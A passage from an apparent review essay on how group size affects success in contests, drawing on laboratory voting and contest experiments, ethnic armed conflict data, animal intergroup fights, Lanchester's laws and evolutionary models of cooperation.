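An election is also an all-or-nothing contest, but voting is more trouble for some people than for others. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, reproduced this difference in laboratory elections by giving participants different costs of voting. The side with more votes won, and each of its supporters received the same amount, so the prize was public. Electorates ranged from three people, divided one against two, to 51.

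Levine and Palfrey found that turnout was lower in larger electorates and higher in elections expected to be close. Supporters of the less popular side voted at a higher rate (the underdog effect), but the more popular side still won more often.

In these elections theory predicts that the larger side will win more often. A side that wants more votes has to draw on supporters who find voting more and more costly, so its marginal cost rises even though each person votes only once. The effect is easiest to calculate under proportional power sharing, where each side gets a share of power equal to its share of the vote. Suppose that the electorate is large, that all power is worth Y to each supporter of the side that holds it, and that voting costs are spread evenly upwards from zero. If T_A and T_B are the two sides' votes, a supporter of A votes when the cost is below

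Y × T_B / (T_A + T_B)²

Turnout rates are proportional to these cut-offs, so A's rate divided by B's is T_B/T_A. Each side's vote is its size times its turnout rate, so the ratio of votes is the square root of the ratio of sizes. This size exponent of one-half is the same as for a public prize with quadratic cost. If the larger side had nine supporters for every four on the smaller side, it would turn out at two-thirds of the smaller side's rate but still get three votes for every two cast by the smaller side.

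Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) compared power sharing with winner-take-all elections in the laboratory. Their results broadly supported the theory, including its prediction that the underdog's higher turnout only partly makes up for its smaller numbers. Of the experiments described here, these elections come closest to testing the rising-cost mechanism. But a group's cost rises here because some members have higher voting costs than others, not because each member finds each further unit of effort harder.

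Turnout levels matched the predictions less well. According to Zhang's summary of Levine and Palfrey's results, people voted less than predicted in electorates of three, about as much as predicted in electorates of nine, and more than predicted in electorates of 27 and 51. *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game* (Kuo and Wang, 2013) replicated the nine-person elections and found the same underdog effect but significantly higher turnout. Allowing for mistakes explained only part of the difference.

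### Three against five with any contribution

*Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts* (Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy, 2010) provides the clearest case of a larger group winning against the prediction. Teams of three competed against teams of five, and each person could contribute from 0 to 40 points. A team's chance of winning was its share of all the points contributed. The winners divided a private prize of 150 points, equally in one condition and in proportion to their contributions in the other. The 96 students played 80 rounds, and the computer randomly reassigned them to teams before each round.

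Sheremeta's review gives the prize as 150 and the predicted contributions under equal sharing as 7.8 points for each of the three and 2.8 for each of the five. If a point contributed cost a full point, these predictions would require a prize of 300. But each point also paid half a point to every member of the contributor's own team, whether or not the team won. Contributors therefore gave up only half a point for each point they contributed. For a member of the team of five, the first-order condition under equal sharing is

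(150/5) × X_3 / (X_3 + X_5)² = 1/2

where X_3 and X_5 are the teams' total contributions. Doubling both sides gives the condition for a prize of 300 at full cost, so 150 is the right figure for the prize and the predictions are also correct. Both teams have the same reduced cost, so it does not affect the size exponent, which is −1 under equal sharing and 1 when winners divide everything by contribution.

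| Sharing rule | Each of 3, predicted | Each of 3, observed | Each of 5, predicted | Each of 5, observed | Larger team's chance, predicted | Larger team's chance at the observed averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7.8 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 17.4 | 37.5% | 63.4% |
| By contribution | 32.8 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 31.2 | 62.5% | 67.5% |

Under equal sharing, members of the smaller team contributed about twice the predicted amount and members of the larger team about six times. The predicted totals were 23 points for the smaller team and 14 for the larger, but the actual totals averaged 50 and 87. These averages imply a size exponent of about 1.07, close to the value of 1 that would result if people contributed the same amount whatever the size of their team.

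Members of the larger team also earned more, 77.4 points a round compared with 69.9 for members of the smaller team. When payoffs are calculated correctly, the theory predicts the reverse, with 55.5 points for members of the larger team and 75.2 for members of the smaller one. Kugler and colleagues' published predictions are too high because their calculation gives every winner the whole prize.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of group size. Each participant had 40 points to spend, so, as Kugler and colleagues acknowledge, the team of five was richer as well as larger. The same people also played in both kinds of team, and under equal sharing, their contributions in the small and large teams had a correlation of 0.76. Many participants may have settled on an amount they were comfortable with and given about that much in either team.

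### One person against a group

Other experiments set a single person against a group. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) and a 2011 experiment by Ahn, Isaac and Salmon included contests of one against four and four against four. Both used the lottery form of contest with constant costs.

Sheremeta describes the winners as splitting a prize of v equally but gives the predicted total for each group of four as v/4. That prediction is correct only for a public prize, where every winner receives v. If the four winners split v, each group should spend v/16. Abbink and colleagues' prediction that spending does not depend on group size also requires a public prize. The size exponent is then zero, so the single person and the group of four should spend the same amount.

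In both experiments, the group's total effort increased with its size, and the single person was unlikely to win. Ke (2013) used a similar design with one person against two, and the pair put in more effort in total. Sheremeta does not say whether the prize in Ke's experiment was public or private, but in theory the pair is never the favourite with either kind of prize when costs are constant.

When an experiment pits one person against a group, the single player has nobody to free-ride on, but also nobody to be loyal to or copy. Kugler and colleagues had a related concern, and avoided teams of fewer than three because they thought two people reciprocate differently from three or more. A contest of three against five is therefore better evidence about the effect of group size than a contest of one against four, which may mostly show how being in a group changes people.

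### Why over-contribution favours the larger group

In almost all experiments on group contests, people contribute more than theory predicts. Sheremeta reports group totals of up to five times the equilibrium amount. If everyone overcontributes, the larger group gains more because it has more members.

In the running example with constant costs, suppose each person gives some fixed amount on top of the equilibrium contribution.

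| Extra contribution per person | Public prize: A's total | Public prize: B's total | A's chance | Private prize: A's total | Private prize: B's total | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 2.4 | 5.3 | 30.8% |
| 1 | 34 | 29 | 54.0% | 11.4 | 9.3 | 54.9% |
| 5 | 70 | 45 | 60.9% | 47.4 | 25.3 | 65.2% |

With the private prize, an extra 0.6 per person is enough to make group A, which has nine members, more likely to win than its rival. As the extra amount grows, the equilibrium contributions matter less, and A's chance of winning approaches its share of the people, 9/13.

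The effect of contributing more than the equilibrium amount depends on whether the excess is a fixed sum or a multiple of that amount. If everybody gave three times their equilibrium contribution, the ratio of the groups' totals would not change, and the smaller group would still be more likely to win the private prize. The larger group takes the lead only if its members exceed their equilibrium contributions by a larger multiple than the smaller group's members do, as Kugler and colleagues observed.

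In Kugler and colleagues' experiment, the fortieth point cost as much as the first, so a win for the larger group in such an experiment is not evidence for the theory that rising costs favour large groups. Rising costs would also have kept the size exponent below 1, with members of the larger team giving less than members of the smaller one, but they gave slightly more.

### Which explanation makes the excess grow with size

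The extra contributions in the table are assumed. A self-interested member would give less when colleagues gave more. Sheremeta's review covers several explanations for why people don't, and these differ in what they imply about group size.

#### Joy of winning

People may enjoy winning in itself. They overspend even in contests between individuals, where median overspending across 30 experiments was 72 per cent. But when costs are constant, joy of winning does not favour the larger group. Every winner feels it, so it works like a public prize added to the money. If winning is worth an extra 25 to everyone in the running example, and the prize is private, victory is worth 36.1 to each member of A and 50 to each member of B. A's chance then rises from 31 to 42 per cent. A greater joy of winning would raise it further, but never above 50 per cent.

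A larger group would gain more if its members enjoyed winning more than a smaller group's members did, but beating a larger rival could just as plausibly be more satisfying.

#### Group loyalty

Loyal members care about what their colleagues win, and members of a larger group have more colleagues. Suppose that each person values a colleague's winnings half as much as their own. With a public prize of 100, victory is worth 500 to each member of A and 250 to each member of B, and A wins two times in three. With a private prize, A's chance is 47 per cent. Even if members valued their colleagues' winnings as much as their own, A would only tie with B, because both groups would be competing for the same total of 100.

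Together, loyalty and the joy of winning can explain more than either can alone. If winning is also worth an extra 25 to each person, and members also value their colleagues' enjoyment of it at half their own, group A wins the private prize 59 per cent of the time.

The design of Kugler and colleagues' experiment also gave people who were loyal to their teammates a stronger reason to contribute in the larger team. Each contributed point returned half a point to every team member, for a total of 2.5 points in a team of five and 1.5 in a team of three. Even with no rival and no prize, someone in the larger team who valued teammates' earnings at a quarter of their own would have had reason to contribute. Someone in the smaller team would have had to value them at half their own.

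Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured participants' social attitudes before a conflict game and concluded that parochial altruism, generosity towards one's own group combined with hostility towards outsiders, motivated the conflict. Sheremeta considers the wider evidence mixed. Most studies find generosity within groups, but fewer find hostility to outsiders.

Loyalty also can't explain the largest excesses. In a contest of four against four with a public prize, two groups of completely loyal members would each spend four times the equilibrium amount, because four people acting as one would choose that total. Some groups spent five times the equilibrium amount. Kugler and colleagues' participants were also anonymous and changed teams every round, so they had little time to develop loyalty, though Kugler and colleagues cite evidence that people can identify with a group as soon as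 they are assigned to it.

#### Mistakes

Mistakes favour the larger group more directly. Contributions cannot be negative, so when the best contribution is close to zero, nearly all mistakes consist of contributing too much. The best contribution is closest to zero in large groups.

Someone with 40 points to spend who chooses at random gives 20 on average, whatever the size of the team. This is 12 points more than predicted for a member of the team of three and 17 more than predicted for a member of the team of five. If a fifth of all choices were random and the rest followed the prediction, the larger team would spend slightly more in total than the smaller one.

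Mistakes should become rarer with practice, however, and contributions under equal sharing hardly changed over Kugler and colleagues' 80 rounds. In their second experiment, with three teams of three, contributions fell, but so slowly that they would have needed several hundred rounds to reach the prediction. Kugler and colleagues suggest that people who know they are in an experiment may also feel they are supposed to contribute something. Unlike mistakes, this feeling would not fade with practice.

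#### Conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators give more when their colleagues do. Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova (2020), in *Conditional cooperation in group contests*, looked for them in 14 groups of four that played 20 rounds against a fixed rival. People who had given less than their group's average raised their contribution in the next round 47 per cent of the time and lowered it 24 per cent. Those who had given more raised it 35 per cent of the time and lowered it 45 per cent.

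The exception was groups that had lost after contributing less than their rivals, where 57 per cent of members already above the average raised their contributions again. Losing because of low effort seems to have encouraged these members to contribute more, whatever their colleagues had done.

Conditional cooperation can help keep contributions high, but it doesn't explain why they start high, and it doesn't depend directly on group size. It could still benefit large groups. When the same people move between teams of three and five, as in Kugler and colleagues' experiment, they may all learn the same idea of a normal contribution and apply it in both. If everyone gives that amount, the size exponent is 1.

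Mistakes and a shared idea of a normal contribution fit the Kugler results best, because both would lead people to give similar amounts in the two teams. Loyalty may matter more where people know their colleagues and keep working with them. These experiments can't fully separate the explanations, since people who give about 17 points in teams of either size could be confused, loyal or following a habit.

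#### An experiment with rising costs

Sheremeta's review left contests with rising marginal costs as an open question for experiments. An experiment could test this by rerunning a contest between teams of three and five for an equally shared private prize, but with a quadratic cost and no bonus for teammates. If players are self-interested, the larger team's chance of winning should then rise from 37.5 to 50 per cent. If people instead prefer to contribute a particular amount, the change in cost should make less difference.

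Physical work naturally gets harder as people do more of it, because they get tired. In a field experiment by Erev and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, people picked 35 per cent more oranges when their group competed with another for a bonus. But the experiment compared ways of paying the pickers, not groups of different sizes.

### Punishment and communication

Abbink and colleagues also let group members punish one another. This should make no difference if players are self-interested, but it raised contributions further. Sheremeta reports that group totals with punishment reached up to nine times the equilibrium. If a public prize is worth 100 to each winner, a group of four would then spend 225 instead of 25, or about 56 per person for an even chance of winning 100. Each person would lose about six on average. Punishment can therefore lead a group to spend far more than is best for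 its members, but a group that punishes free-riders may outcompete one that doesn't, as happened in an experiment by Sääksvuori and colleagues that Sheremeta cites.

A person who competes alone has no colleagues to punish or be punished by, so punishment could widen the gap between a lone competitor and a group of four. It is harder to predict whether punishment would help a group of five against a group of three, because members of both groups can use it.

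Communication helped the larger group in an experiment by Zhang, who let group members exchange messages for 90 seconds before each round. The group of five won 88 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent without communication. In about two-thirds of rounds it contributed exactly four tokens, the smallest number that guarantees victory, and its members often took turns keeping their token. The group of three contributed nothing in 59 per cent of rounds, compared with 8 per cent without communication. In their single-round contests, Rapoport and Bornstein had similarly found that discussion raised contributions in the larger groups but not in the smaller ones.

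Members who talked could still break their promises. Zhang compared their groups with groups whose members had to agree unanimously on one contribution and share its cost. Groups of five that had to agree won 89 per cent of the time, almost the same as those that could only talk. This supports the theory that free-riding and poor coordination hurt the larger group more. But the larger group also had five tokens to the smaller group's three, so the smaller group could not have matched it once the larger group was organised.

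Communication within groups, like punishment, often makes both sides spend more. In experiments by Cason and colleagues that Sheremeta reviews, groups consistently chose to let their members communicate even though this left them worse off. Communication between rival groups, by contrast, could reduce or even end the conflict.

### Who starts the conflict

In all of the experiments above, the contest takes place whether or not anybody wants it. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) instead let participants choose between a contest and a fixed payment. The sides were one against one, two against two, or two against one. If they disagreed about whether to fight, a coin toss decided.

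The payment was slightly more than a self-interested player could expect to earn from the contest, so in theory nobody should have chosen to fight. The prize was private, but each pair had to agree on a joint effort and split its cost equally, which removed free-riding. Without free-riding, and with constant costs, one person and a pair competing for a private prize should tie, which corresponds to a size exponent of zero. Ke and colleagues also kept each person's expected earnings from fighting the same in every treatment.

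People were nevertheless more likely to choose conflict when they would fight in a pair than alone. The difference was greatest when a pair faced one person and when partners had chosen to stay together after earlier rounds. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the satisfaction of fighting alongside a partner and, when a pair faced one person, to a biased view of the pair's strength.

Kugler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people showed a similar bias, expecting larger teams to win even though those teams had no advantage in resources. The bias does not by itself explain why members of larger groups contribute so much, because in the lottery model, someone who thinks their side is already well ahead has less reason to add to its effort. But it can explain why these members start contests that leave them with less money, on average, than staying out would have.

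## Ethnic conflict and contests between animal groups

Whether a group fights is a separate question from how hard its members fight or how often it wins. Ke and colleagues studied the choice to fight in the laboratory. In *Groups in conflict*, Mayoral and Ray (2022) ask whether the ethnic groups in armed conflict with the state tend to be large or small.

### Why a small group may fight for oil

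In Mayoral and Ray's model, a group either accepts a peaceful division of a prize or fights the rest of society for all of it. If it fights, a leader on each side sets everyone's effort to maximize the members' average payoff, so there is no free-riding. Mayoral and Ray acknowledge in an earlier version, *Groups in Conflict* (2016), that this setup leaves out part of what makes large groups different from small ones.

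Suppose the prize is oil under the group's homeland, worth 100 for every person in the country, and the cost of effort is quadratic. In peacetime the government shares the revenue equally, so everyone gets 100. In a war, the winner keeps all of it. A group with 10 per cent of the population would win only one time in four, but victory would bring each member 1,000. Expected winnings are 250 each and the effort costs 94, so fighting is worth 156 to each member and the group fights. A group with 40 per cent of the population would win 45 per cent of the time, but it would divide the oil among four times as many people. Fighting is then worth only 81 to each member, so the group accepts its equal share.

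Small groups fight in this model because their chance of winning is high relative to their share of the population, even though it is lower than a large group's. Mayoral and Ray prove that whenever marginal cost rises with effort, groups below some threshold size prefer to fight for a private prize. With quadratic cost, the threshold is a quarter of the population. They add that a group must also be large enough to threaten the state.

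Their example of a public prize is airtime on national television, which a religious group wants for religious programmes and everyone else wants for secular ones. In peacetime, each side gets half. Winning all of it is worth the same to each person on either side, so everybody puts in the same effort and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the population. The table shows what fighting is worth to each member if the cost of effort is quadratic and all the airtime is worth 100.

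| Group's share of the population | Private prize: chance of winning | Private prize: payoff from fighting (peace pays 100) | Public prize: chance of winning | Public prize: payoff from fighting (peace pays 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 156 | 10% | 5.5 |
| 25% | 37% | 100 | 25% | 15.6 |
| 40% | 45% | 81 | 40% | 28 |
| 70% | 60% | 69 | 70% | 59.5 |

For the public prize, fighting is worthwhile only for groups with more than about 62 per cent of the population.

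This result depends heavily on what each group would get in peace. A group with 70 per cent of the population gets 70 per cent of the oil if oil is divided equally among people, but only half the airtime if airtime is divided equally between the two groups. If the government divided airtime in proportion to population, the group would get 70 in peace and 59.5 from fighting, and no group would gain by going to war. The part of the theory about public prizes therefore applies to countries where large groups have less influence than their numbers would justify.

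Leaving out free-riding matters less. Including it would move the thresholds, but small groups would still fight over private prizes and large groups over public ones. If members chose their own efforts at quadratic cost, the two sides would be equally likely to win a private prize, and in groups of thousands each person's cost of effort would be close to zero. Every group with less than half the population would then gain by fighting over a private prize, and every group with more than half would gain by fighting over a public one. Mayoral and Ray argue that Olson's free-rider theory makes no prediction about public prizes. That may be true of Olson's own argument, but Esteban and Ray's model, which includes free-riding, predicts that the larger group is more likely to win.

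### Armed conflict in 145 countries

Mayoral and Ray took the homelands of 929 ethnic groups from an atlas that Soviet geographers published in 1964. Many homelands cross borders, so they counted a group separately in each country, which gave 1,475 groups in 145 countries, with data from 1960 to 2006. They classed a group as in conflict in any year when it fought the state and more than 25 people died in battle. Groups were in conflict in about 4 per cent of the yearly observations.

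Group size alone made no clear difference to the number of years spent in conflict. Larger groups spent slightly more, but the p-value was 0.555, so a relation at least this strong would appear more than half the time if size had no effect.

The results changed when Mayoral and Ray took the prize into account. They measured the private prize by the area of oil fields under a group's homeland, multiplied by the world price of oil. For the public prize, they used an index of missing political and civil rights from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms. They reasoned that where people have few rights, a group gains more by seizing power or forcing the government to grant those rights. War can itself destroy rights, so they used the ratings for 1972 to 1975 and looked only at later conflicts.

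Oil made larger groups less prone to conflict relative to smaller ones (p = 0.016), and a lack of rights made them more prone (p = 0.014). The main estimates compare groups within the same country and year, and control for factors such as mountainous terrain, distance from the capital and whether the group is in power.

The effect of group size in any one year is small. When two groups' shares of the population differ by 23 percentage points (one standard deviation), the larger is about 4 per cent less likely to be in conflict in a given year if both have plenty of oil and full political rights, and 5.5 per cent more likely if they have neither. The average risk is about 4 in 100, so these differences amount to about a fifth of a percentage point. But the estimates control for whether the group was fighting the year before, and conflicts tend to continue, so Mayoral and Ray's figures imply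 that a permanent difference in size would eventually have about ten times as large an effect.

#### How well the result holds up

The result for oil also appears when the private prize is mines or land. Oil in a group's own homeland matters more than oil elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if people fight to keep what they regard as theirs. Mayoral and Ray also followed the same groups over time, as new discoveries and price changes altered the value of their oil, and again found that oil affected small groups more.

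A rival explanation is that oil lets small groups buy weapons that large groups can afford anyway. Mayoral and Ray reply that this would only let small groups catch up, whereas in their data small groups with a lot of oil fight more than large ones. They also considered whether small groups fight because governments exclude them from power, but found similar results when they looked only at excluded groups.

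The evidence on public prizes is weaker. The effect of missing rights is no longer statistically significant when land is the private prize (p = 0.26) or when the sample leaves out East and Central Africa (p = 0.16). That region accounts for 15 per cent of all observations but 30 per cent of those with conflict. Child mortality, another measure of what a group might gain from a better government, is significant on its own but not once oil is included.

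A lack of rights may also matter because it takes away a large group's alternative to fighting. In a democracy, a large group can often get what it wants by voting, while a small one can't. The data would then show the same pattern even if power were worth no more in a dictatorship than in a democracy.

Many conflicts are about both kinds of prize. Mayoral and Ray mention Sudan's second civil war, which was about religion and culture but also oil, and the violence in Rwanda, during which people seized land.

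The data record whether a group was in conflict, but not how much effort its members made or whether it won, so they can't be used to estimate the size exponent. A group that fights for twenty years without success counts as being in conflict twenty times as often as one that wins within a year. Mayoral and Ray found similar results when they counted only the years in which conflicts began, but they warn that the start of a conflict is hard to date. They leave open which side attacked first, since a group may be resisting a government that has sent settlers to its land.

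### Do larger animal groups win?

*Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of encounters between groups of the same species, including wolves, lions, hyenas, meerkats and several kinds of monkey. Larger groups won more often in 25 of the studies. This was true of 80 per cent of the studies of contests over territory and 69 per cent of those over a particular source of food.

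Seven of the other eight studies detected no effect of size, though some may have recorded too few encounters to detect one. The eighth, of vervet monkeys, found that smaller groups won more often. The review counts each study as a single yes or no, so it shows that an advantage for larger groups is common but not how large it is.

Total group size can be a misleading measure of strength when only some members fight. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male most strongly influenced which group won. Green and colleagues suggest that old males help because they have been in so many fights. Group strength therefore depends partly on numbers and partly on the oldest male, which places these fights between contests decided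 by the sum of efforts and best-shot contests.

Location can matter more than group size. *The role of the residence-effect on the outcome of intergroup encounters* reports on 759 encounters among eight groups of Verreaux's sifakas, a lemur from Madagascar. How heavily the groups used the area where they met affected which group won, but their relative size did not.

The value of the prize to a group also varies from day to day. Among red-tailed monkeys, groups that had recently arrived at a feeding site tended to beat groups that had been there for at least half an hour. According to *Wins and losses in intergroup conflicts reflect energy balance in red-tailed monkeys*, the winners had less energy than usual beforehand and recovered within a day, while the losers were already well fed. A hungry group has more to gain from the same site, which can outweigh a difference in numbers.

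A large group can win more contests without its members eating better. Capuchin monkeys in larger groups take in fruit less efficiently because they compete with one another for it. *Environmental fluctuations alter the competitive trade-offs of group size* found that larger groups make up for some of this by displacing smaller groups, which gets them better feeding places in the dry season. This resembles a contest for a partly private prize, in which a larger group's advantage has to compensate its members for sharing the prize with more companions.

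Group size may also affect how fierce contests become. In the basic contest model with a public prize and quadratic cost, total spending is highest when the groups are equal in size. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of encounters between primate groups, cites some studies in which closely matched groups were more likely to fight physically. But in other species, contests escalate more often when one side clearly outnumbers the other and uses its numbers to intimidate. An attack on a much weaker group may cost the attackers very little. The basic model leaves out this possibility because its cost of effort does not depend on the opponent's strength.

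#### Monkeys that run away

Field experiments can show directly whether individuals hold back. *Cheating monkeys undermine group strength in enemy territory* (2012) reports an experiment in which researchers played sounds through a loudspeaker to imitate a group intruding on capuchins. After controlling for relative group size, the odds that a monkey fled were 91 per cent lower in the centre of its group's range than at the edge, and the odds that it rushed towards the speaker were more than six times as high.

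When a large group enters its neighbours' range, many of its members are therefore likely to flee, while a small group defending its own range can rely on most of its members to fight. The researchers suggest that this is why large groups don't take over all the land around them. A group's effective size also depends on where it fights. For example, out of the same twenty monkeys, fifteen may fight at home but only five elsewhere.

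This experiment shows that individuals hold back more when they have less at stake. Because the comparison controls for group size, it does not show that individuals hold back more in larger groups, which Olson's argument requires.

### Vervet monkeys and the cost of assembling

*Drivers and outcomes of between-group conflict in vervet monkeys* comes closer to testing that argument. It found that groups were more likely to win if they were smaller and had fewer adult females. The researchers were surprised and suggested free-riding as a possible reason. They pointed to earlier work on sifakas in which groups of intermediate size did best, perhaps because members of the largest groups left the fighting to others.

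Another explanation for the vervets, proposed by Gareta García and colleagues, is that members of a large group are too scattered to gather in time. They used more than 5,000 observations of three groups in South Africa, which averaged 21, 34 and 51 monkeys. The smallest group was usually spread over 20 to 50 metres, the middle one over 50 to 100, and the largest over more than 100. The relation between size and spread was stronger in winter, when food is scarce.

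They then looked at 71 encounters among these three groups and a fourth. They recorded each group's spread in four categories, and the more compact group was more likely to win. Each category of difference multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.7, so being one category more compact would raise an otherwise even chance of winning to about 63 per cent. The multiplier is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 2.6.

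These observations do not rule out free-riding, because the analysis of wins did not include group size. Large groups are more spread out, so the apparent effect of spread may be due to some other disadvantage of size. Nearly half of the encounters were between the smallest group and the largest. If the smallest group contained unusually determined fighters, compactness would appear to help even if it made no difference. Gareta García and colleagues advise caution because they studied so few groups and the smallest may have been unusual.

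#### How many monkeys turn up

The paper's mathematical model shows how scattering could cancel an advantage in numbers. A group of n monkeys competes for a tree that can feed ten. Each monkey can eat at most one unit of food, so a group of up to ten can eat its fill, while a larger group has to share the ten units equally. The prize is therefore public in groups of up to ten and private in larger ones.

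When a group outgrows one tree, its members spread over several, and gathering them for a fight becomes costly. In the model's main example, the group's total cost rises by about 5 units around each multiple of ten members. Each monkey's probability of joining the fight is proportional to its share of the food minus its share of this cost.

The expected number of fighters is that probability times the number of monkeys. If monkeys are as willing to fight as the model allows, this number equals the group's total food minus its total cost of gathering.

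| Group size | Total food from victory | Total cost of gathering | Chance that each member joins | Expected number of fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.3 | 85% | 7.7 |
| 15 | 10 | 5.0 | 33% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.5 | 13% | 2.5 |

A group of nine brings more fighters than a group of four and will probably win. The group of nine also brings three times as many fighters as a group of 20. In a group of 25, nobody fights because the cost of gathering equals the value of the food.

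In the table, the cost of gathering makes the larger group weaker; sharing the food would not be enough to put it at a disadvantage. Without that cost, each member of a group of 20 would be half as motivated as each member of a group of ten, but there would be twice as many members, so both groups would send ten fighters.

The model is an illustration and doesn't fit the vervets numerically, since all the groups in the field study had more than 20 members and still fought. It also leaves out free-riding in the usual sense. A monkey in the model considers what it would gain from victory and what it would lose by joining, but not whether its participation would change the result. In a contest with free-riding, that consideration leads members of large groups to hold back.

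Observing what absent monkeys do afterwards could help distinguish the two explanations. Gareta García and colleagues point out that a monkey that stays away and gets none of the food is better described as a loner than a free-rider. If absent monkeys usually arrive in time to eat, free-riding becomes more plausible.

### Do battles follow Lanchester's laws?

Lanchester's square law may hold for animals that can gang up on an opponent, and his linear law for those that have to fight one against one. If so, a small force of strong fighters should do relatively well in tunnels or among obstacles, and a large force of weak fighters should do relatively well in the open.

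Experiments with ants support this prediction. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* reports battles run first in a computer game and then between large Australian meat ants and smaller Argentine ants. The researchers kept the number of meat ants constant and varied the number of Argentine ants. In both the game and the real battles, the smaller army of stronger fighters did better on complex ground than in the open. Dr Lymbery, one of the researchers, explains in *Ant wars*, an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, that obstacles make it harder for a large army to surround its enemies.

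Fire ants gave a less clear result. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* describes laboratory contests between colonies with the same total weight of ants, some made up of many small workers and others of fewer large ones. The death rate in colonies of small workers did not differ significantly between tunnels and open arenas, although the laws predict more deaths in tunnels, where small workers can't concentrate their attacks.

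These experiments mostly test whether terrain changes how much numbers matter. The square law makes the more exact prediction that doubling a side's numbers quadruples its strength, but an army can benefit from open ground even if doubling its numbers only triples its strength. Cerny and Blumstein (2018) noted that studies of dominance between animal species had tested only the corollaries of Lanchester's laws, and set out to test the laws themselves. *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022), which used battles between termite colonies, still described the models as not thoroughly tested.

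Records of human battles have generally not supported the square law, even where soldiers could concentrate their fire. Numbers may still matter in war, but doubling an army need not double the number of people shooting at any moment, because some troops may be out of range, held in reserve or unwilling to expose themselves. The laws' assumption that everyone present fights can be far from true, as the capuchins that ran from a loudspeaker show.

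### How evolution could produce the effort

Free-riding can appear among animals even if they don't calculate their best effort. If some individuals inherit a tendency to fight less, they bear less of the burden while still sharing in what their group wins, so they may leave more offspring than their companions. But groups with many such individuals lose more often. Biologists use evolutionary models to work out which effect is stronger.

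#### Rival groups and nature

In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) compares two situations in which early humans might have worked together. In "us versus nature", a group hunts large game or defends itself against predators, and its success depends only on its own effort. In "us versus them", groups compete directly, and each gets a share of the resources equal to its share of the groups' total strength. Members of a group share the benefit equally, but each bears the burden of their own effort.

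Against nature, a little effort may achieve almost nothing. Suppose that success is worth b to each member, that a unit of effort costs c, and that a group needs a strength of X₀ to succeed half the time. Gavrilets combines members' efforts with the same kind of function as Cheikbossian and Fayat, so their complementarity parameter σ can be used here. Effort evolves only if

(b / cX₀) × n^(1/σ − 1) > 1

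When efforts simply add up (σ = 1), the second factor is 1 and group size makes no difference. When σ is lower, larger groups have an advantage. If b/cX₀ is 0.4 and σ is two-thirds, the left-hand side is 0.8 for a group of four, which makes no effort, and 1.2 for a group of nine, which does make an effort. Gavrilets also considers groups that combine their members' efforts poorly (σ above 1), where larger groups are less likely to act.

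Against rival groups, some effort always evolves. If nobody fights, a group that makes even a slight effort takes nearly everything, so a population without effort can't last. When all members contribute, each gives

(1 + b) / (nc)

With b and c both equal to 1, each member contributes 0.5 in a group of four and 0.22 in a group of nine, so the group's total effort is 2 in both cases. Total effort is likewise the same for both sizes in the contest for a public prize with constant costs. But all competing groups in Gavrilets's model are the same size, so the formula can be used to compare populations with different group sizes, not to predict which of two unequal groups would win.

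The model predicts that if group members can't combine their efforts well, about one individual per group does nearly all the work and the rest free-ride. Gavrilets compares this with chimpanzee groups, where a few "impact hunters" and "impact patrollers" do most of the hunting and border patrolling.

The ability to collaborate can itself evolve, but it requires a larger brain, which reduces fitness. In contests between groups of size n, selection favours the ability only if the proportional loss of fitness is below ln(n)/(n − 1). This limit is 0.46 for a group of four and 0.27 for a group of nine, so the ability evolves less easily in larger groups, even though it would help them most. Gavrilets concludes that humans probably learned to collaborate by fighting other groups and only later applied the skill to hunting, but accepts that this order still needs evidence.

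#### Dilution and political power

*The dynamics of cooperation, power, and inequality in a group-structured society* (Tverskoi, Senthilnathan and Gavrilets, 2021) models human groups whose political power depends on their wealth. Each person chooses whether to contribute to the group's production, at a cost of 1. With X contributors, a group produces 100 × X/(X + 5), and each member gets this amount divided by n^δ, where n is the group's size and δ is the rivalry of the good. Groups can also pool what they produce and divide the proceeds of a joint project according to their power.

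If joint projects offer little, each group keeps its own production, and the number of contributors is easy to work out. In a group of ten with a private good, a second contributor adds 11.9 units to the group's production and gets 1.19 of them, which is worth the cost. A third would get back only 0.89, so the group has two contributors. The table applies the same reasoning to four groups, assuming that a group's power is its share of all wealth and that each person starts with one unit.

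| Group size | Private good: contributors | Private good: share of power | Public good: contributors | Public good: share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 36% | 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 2 | 27% | 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 1 | 22% | 15 | 28% |
| 20 | 0 | 15% | 17 | 30% |

The smallest group produces the most and is the most powerful when the good is private, as Olson would have predicted, but the order is reversed when the good is public. The two cases differ only in how much the benefit shrinks as it is divided among more people.

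Tverskoi and colleagues found that Olson's pattern also disappears when joint projects between groups are valuable enough. Larger groups are usually the first to join these projects and end up with more power, even if the good is private. But with a fully private good, a very large group may stop producing and drop out of the joint project, because no member's share makes contributing worthwhile.

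#### Bravery in large groups

*The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) studies two inherited traits. Belligerence makes a group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win. Both reduce an individual's chance of surviving, but they can still spread because group members are partly related, so a victory also benefits relatives who carry the same genes. Bravery brings twice the benefit of belligerence because it helps in defence as well as attack. Both traits evolve more easily if victors can settle the defeated group's territory than if they only take some of its resources.

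Whether bravery can evolve in large groups depends on the contest success function, which relates each group's chance of winning to the two groups' strengths. The ratio form, which includes the lottery and Tullock's more general formula, uses one group's strength divided by the other's, while the difference form uses one group's strength minus the other's.

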